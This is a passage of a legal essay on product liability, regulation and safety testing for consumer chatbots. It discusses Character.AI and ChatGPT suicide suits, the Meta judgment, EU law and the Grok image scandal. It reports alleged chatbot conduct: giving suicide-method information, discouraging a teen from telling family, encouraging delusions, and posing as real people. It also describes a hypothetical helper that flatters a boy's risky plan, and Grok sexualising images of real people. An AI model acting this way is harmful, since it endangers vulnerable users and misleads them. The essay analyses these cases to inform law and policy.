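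The speech argument has precedent. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia to pick mushrooms to eat. A federal appeals court refused to apply product liability to the ideas in a book, but suggested that software might be treated differently if it fails to do what its makers designed it to do. A chatbot resembles both the book and the software, since it is software that produces advice.

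The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida faced this problem in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), a suit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide after months of conversations with invented characters on the Character.AI app. The company argued that the app was not a product and that the First Amendment barred every claim. Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she treated the app as a product for claims that arose from its defects, but not for claims that arose from ideas or expressions within it.

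Conway also wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character.AI's output is speech", as Legal Newsline reported. She did not rule that chatbot output is never speech, and Legal Reader notes that she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary from a free-speech organisation, criticises her for giving only a "cursory analysis" of the First Amendment. The criticism has some force, because courts have long protected books and films from similar suits, and she did not settle why a chatbot's words should be treated differently.

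Her distinction works well for the parts of a product around the model. A missing age check or a parent alert that never arrives is a defect regardless of what the chatbot writes. The distinction works less well for the homework helper's praise. "That sounds like a mature decision" is expression, but it is also the predictable result of a reward signal and a sixty-word limit, so a court could reasonably treat it as either expression or a defect.

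In another Florida federal court, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT can't be considered a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The suits there concern the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, and OpenAI also argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The plaintiffs amended their suits, and OpenAI again asked the court to dismiss them in November (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

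### How *Garcia* ended

Garcia's case never went to trial, so no court has found that Character.AI caused her son's death. The best-known claims in the case are allegations that the judge had to accept as true when she ruled. Garcia alleges that the app was rated suitable for twelve-year-olds until August 2024 and that its characters insisted they were real people. She also alleges that the app's founders, then engineers at Google, asked in 2021 to release an earlier chatbot, and that Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. If that is true, Google had already decided that closely related technology was not ready for the public.

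Google remained a defendant because Conway thought it could be liable as the maker of a component. Google strongly disagreed and said it had not created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it". Conway dismissed the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, and the claims against Google's parent company.

In January 2026, the parties reached a "mediated settlement in principle", according to the Florida court filing. It still had to be finalised and approved by the court (Gulf News, *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*). *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026) reports four other settled cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The settlement terms were not available. Conway's order remains one trial judge's early view, which other courts may follow or ignore.

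Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, partly because of lawsuits, as the headline of CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) indicates. Disney agreed to pay $20 million to license some of Character.AI's intellectual property, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026), and the platform will close if no suitable buyer appears. Bankruptcy normally pauses private lawsuits and makes injured people share what is left with other creditors. A family suing a six-person homework company faces the same problem, so its lawyers will seriously consider suing the large developer behind the model.

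### What *Raine* has and hasn't decided

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. In August his parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman. They allege that ChatGPT, which he had first used for schoolwork, gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI weakened its safeguards and cut short the safety testing of GPT-4o. The allegation about testing is consistent with reports that OpenAI tested the model for catastrophic risks in one week, but those tests did not cover conversations like Adam's.

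The Raines rely on strict product liability. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), published by a University of Minnesota law journal, explains their argument that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's claims that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports that the company also blames what it calls his misuse and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT, and says its terms prohibit asking for advice about suicide.

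The causation argument is serious. A jury would have to compare what happened with what would probably have happened if ChatGPT had responded better, and the full conversations are sealed. The hundred referrals are weaker evidence than they seem, since a safeguard that worked a hundred times can still fail at a critical moment. The claim that his use was unforeseeable looks weaker still. OpenAI had long tested its models on questions about suicide and self-harm, which it would have had no reason to do unless it expected users to ask them.

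No court appears to have ruled on these points. In early 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy ordered that *Raine* and similar California cases be handled together. The order, the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), decides only how the cases will proceed. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases, while MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12 and reports that they were paused until a trial judge took over. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, from a group that represents families suing OpenAI, says the cases all allege a defect in GPT-4o, which makes the model's launch and test records relevant to all of them.

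One related ruling shows how specific a defect claim has to be. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged his delusions, and their estates sued separately. In April 2026 a federal judge let both suits continue. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, he reasoned that whether the model encouraged delusions in a way that caused the mother's death was not necessarily the same question as whether it did so in a way that caused Soelberg's. A test for self-harm might therefore help OpenAI in the suit over Soelberg's death but be irrelevant in the suit over his mother's.

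Families have started to ask courts for safety testing as well as money. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, want the court to restrict children's access to ChatGPT until an independent party verifies its safety, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026).

### Developer, product company, contractor, employee

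If the mother's case reached trial, test records would be evidence for and against everyone involved.

| Party | What a court or regulator can ask | Records that help | Records that hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Could it have foreseen this behaviour, and was a safer model available? | Good results in long conversations, and known weaknesses disclosed to customers | A failed test followed by an unexplained launch |
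| Company that builds the product | Did it test its own prompt, filters and age settings? | Tests of the whole product on teenage accounts | The developer's scores and nothing else |
| Contractor | Did it do the work it took on with reasonable care? | Dated logs, and a report that states what it left out | A clean report on the wrong configuration |
| Individual employee | Did this person take part in the wrongdoing? | A written warning to someone who could delay the launch | A message showing that she hid a bad result |

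How the developer and the homework company share the blame depends partly on the cause of the fault. If the model approves of the boy's plan only when it is given the homework company's prompt, the developer has a strong defence. If the model also approves without that prompt, the developer's defence is weaker, but the homework company could still be liable because it chose the model, sold the product to children and could have tested a few such conversations itself. A contract between the two companies can decide which one finally pays, but it normally can't take away the boy's claim.

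The contractor may still be liable to the boy even though it has no contract with him. Many American courts follow a rule that someone who agrees to do safety work for another firm can owe a duty to outsiders if careless work increases the danger, or if people are hurt because the firm relied on that work. The rule could cover a supplier that tested adult accounts and reported that the teenage version was safe. It almost certainly would not cover a rater who chose between two replies on a screen that didn't mention the user's age.

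Plaintiffs rarely sue ordinary engineers, because employers are generally liable for what employees do in the course of their jobs and have more money. An employee can still be liable for a wrong she commits herself, such as falsifying a test result. Plaintiffs more often sue founders and executives. Character.AI's founders argued that the Florida court had no authority over them personally, and Garcia relied on an exception for owners who are the company's "alter ego". The exception requires showing that they controlled the company so completely that it had no real independent existence, that they used it for fraud or another improper purpose, and that this caused the injury. Conway refused to dismiss them at that stage, but the case settled before the court made any finding. Altman is a defendant in *Raine*, but that does not establish that he is personally responsible.

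### The judgment against Meta, and how little of it concerned chatbots

A regulator can sue a company for misleading the public about safety without having to prove that a chatbot caused one boy's illness. New Mexico sued Meta this way, and the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) puts the total Meta was ordered to pay at $942 million. A jury found 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million. A judge then found that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance and ordered $567 million for young people's mental health, along with five years of supervised reforms.

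The claims in the state's briefing concern social media, including recommendation systems that steered children towards sexual material and adults who could find and contact them. The briefing never mentions chatbots. Red-team results for Meta's unreleased AI product came up at the trial, but the state's claims were not about that product. The $942 million is therefore a poor guide to what a company would owe for an unsafe chatbot.

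The case is still useful to people suing chatbot companies. Section 230, a federal law, protects online services from liability for what other people post, and New Mexico avoided it by suing over Meta's design and statements. *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025) reports that a California judge had likewise rejected that defence in social media cases. A chatbot company has an even harder time using Section 230, because its own system writes the replies. Tests by people outside Meta also mattered. *Evidence from CCS Research Center Impacts Landmark Ruling* (NYU Center for Cybersecurity, 2026) reports that investigators created a profile of a 13-year-old girl, which soon attracted solicitations from abusers, and that two researchers who had audited Instagram testified.

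States are now trying the same approach on OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight attorneys general filed suits on 14 October 2026, with long identical passages and many claims that resemble those against Meta. Texas sued under its consumer protection law, alleging that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable without adequate safeguards, according to *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (The Post Newspaper, 2026). These are also allegations. If the cases reach trial, the states will want to compare OpenAI's public statements with its internal scores, and a company that publishes its bad results has less to fear from that comparison.

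### What changes in Europe

The European Union has largely settled whether software counts as a product under liability law, a question American courts are still debating. Its new Product Liability Directive defines software as a product, whether it runs on a phone or on a distant server. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states had until that date to write it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, although a later update that substantially changes one may bring it under the new rules.

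The mother would have to prove that the helper was defective, that her son was injured and that the defect caused the injury, but she would not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and a court must consider foreseeable use and the needs of the intended users. Medically recognised psychological harm counts as an injury. The directive's preamble excludes information as such, for example the content of an e-book, so a defendant could try a European version of the speech argument. That argument would be harder to make, because the preamble also lists AI systems as software that the directive covers.

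Component makers can also be liable. If the rented model is defective, the boy can claim from both the developer and the homework company, and each can owe him the full amount. The developer is not liable if the defect comes from the homework company's design or its instructions to the developer. A toymaker that puts someone else's chatbot in a teddy bear is in the same position as the homework company.

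Two other rules in the directive affect testing. First, once the mother has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Second, responsibility extends past launch. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it released the product, but not if the defect came from an update under its control or from its failure to supply a necessary safety update, so an AI company that changes its model every few weeks can't rely on the tests it ran at launch.

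The EU's AI Act mostly regulates conduct rather than compensating victims. It distinguishes the provider, who develops an AI system or has it developed and sells it under its own name, from the deployer, who uses it professionally. The developer of a general-purpose model is that model's provider. A company that rents such a model to build and sell a homework helper is the provider of the helper, and a school that gives the helper to its pupils is a deployer.

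The strictest duties cover "high-risk" systems. Providers must test these systems before release against measures chosen in advance, while deployers must follow the instructions, supervise the system and monitor it. The homework helper probably isn't high-risk if it only explains algebra, but it would be if a school used it to grade pupils. The high-risk duties are not yet in force, because an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as education and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing.

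### Laws that reach back before the launch

Few American states require consumer chatbot companies to test for everyday harm. California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, comes fairly close. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, which might include a friendly homework helper that remembers past chats. Operators must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and referring users to crisis services, and must publish its details. From July 2027, they must also report each year on their referrals, using evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts. Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

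The law requires companies to have a protocol but does not require them to test it before launch. However, a company that never tested its protocol on a forty-message conversation will struggle to defend it. Breaking a safety law can itself be evidence of negligence.

A few state measures require or reward testing, including the auditing laws California added in 2026 and Illinois's SB 315. In a lawsuit, an audit's value depends on what the auditor tested. A dated report from an outside auditor could help the homework company if the auditor tested the released version, on teenage accounts, in long conversations. An audit of the model developer's protections against bioweapons would not help either side in the boy's case.

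Regulators had a much clearer case in January 2026. Users of X had found that Grok would edit photographs of real people, including children, to undress them or put them in revealing clothes. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 of Grok's images that the tool had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

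Ofcom, the British regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January, and the European Commission followed on 26 January. Both investigations covered the period before the launch as well as the images. Britain's Online Safety Act requires a service to reassess its risks before making a significant change. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to carry out a risk assessment before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on their risks, so the Commission wanted to know whether X had completed and submitted one for Grok. Under either law, a regulator can act on a missing assessment without tracing an injury to a particular reply.

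Opening an investigation does not establish wrongdoing, but a tester would have found this flaw easily with a photograph and one obvious request, and this kind of misuse was already notorious. Within days, X limited the feature to paying users, and it then announced that it had blocked sexualised edits of real people. Reuters reporters still got sexualised images from Grok in February.

The case also exposed a gap in these duties, which applied to X as a platform where people share content. Ofcom said at the time that it could not investigate the making of illegal images in the separate Grok app. The duties would probably not have covered the homework helper either, because it has no public feed. The EU has since taken a more direct approach by banning AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, with effect from 2 December 2026.

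### Does liability make companies stop looking?

A company's lawyers may warn its safety team that if it tests for a flaw and finds it, a plaintiff will use the report against the company in court. In the 1970s, Ford's own crash tests showed that the Pinto's fuel tank was vulnerable. A California jury that heard about the tests awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million. In September 2025, former Meta researchers told the US Senate that the company's lawyers had suppressed research into harm to children in virtual reality. Meta denied this.

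Not knowing about a flaw is usually a poor defence. A company can be negligent if it should have known about the flaw, and strict liability doesn't depend on what it knew. The EU's Product Liability Directive lets a manufacturer argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, but the standard is the state of scientific knowledge, not what the company chose to find out.

That reply depends on injured people suing and winning. Suppose an update has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that would cause $10 million in harm. A test that would certainly find the flaw costs $100,000, and fixing it costs $1 million. If victims recover 30% of their losses, skipping the test costs the company $300,000 on average (0.1 × 0.3 × $10 million), while testing and fixing any flaw costs $200,000 ($100,000 + 0.1 × $1 million). If victims recover only 10%, skipping the test costs $100,000 on average, which is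 less than testing. A 10% recovery rate is quite plausible for consumer chatbots, because a boy who liked the chatbot's reply may never complain, and his family may never connect his illness with a homework app.

The objection is therefore partly right, but it is a stronger argument for requiring tests than for weakening liability. If the law requires a test, a company with no report is breaking the law rather than gaining an advantage. The European disclosure rule isn't enough on its own, because a company can't disclose a test it never ran.

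Lawmakers can also shield some safety work from use in lawsuits. American federal courts already bar plaintiffs from using a later fix to prove that the original product was defective, though California's courts allow it in strict liability cases. After an air crash, the official investigators' report can't be used in a damages suit, but the facts they collected usually can. A similar rule for AI incidents could let the founder write an honest postmortem and still let the mother use her son's conversation, the prompt and the test scores as evidence. Companies can get a rougher version of this protection by having lawyers direct the tests and then claiming that the results are confidential legal advice. That keeps bad results from the family and may also keep them from the engineers who need them.
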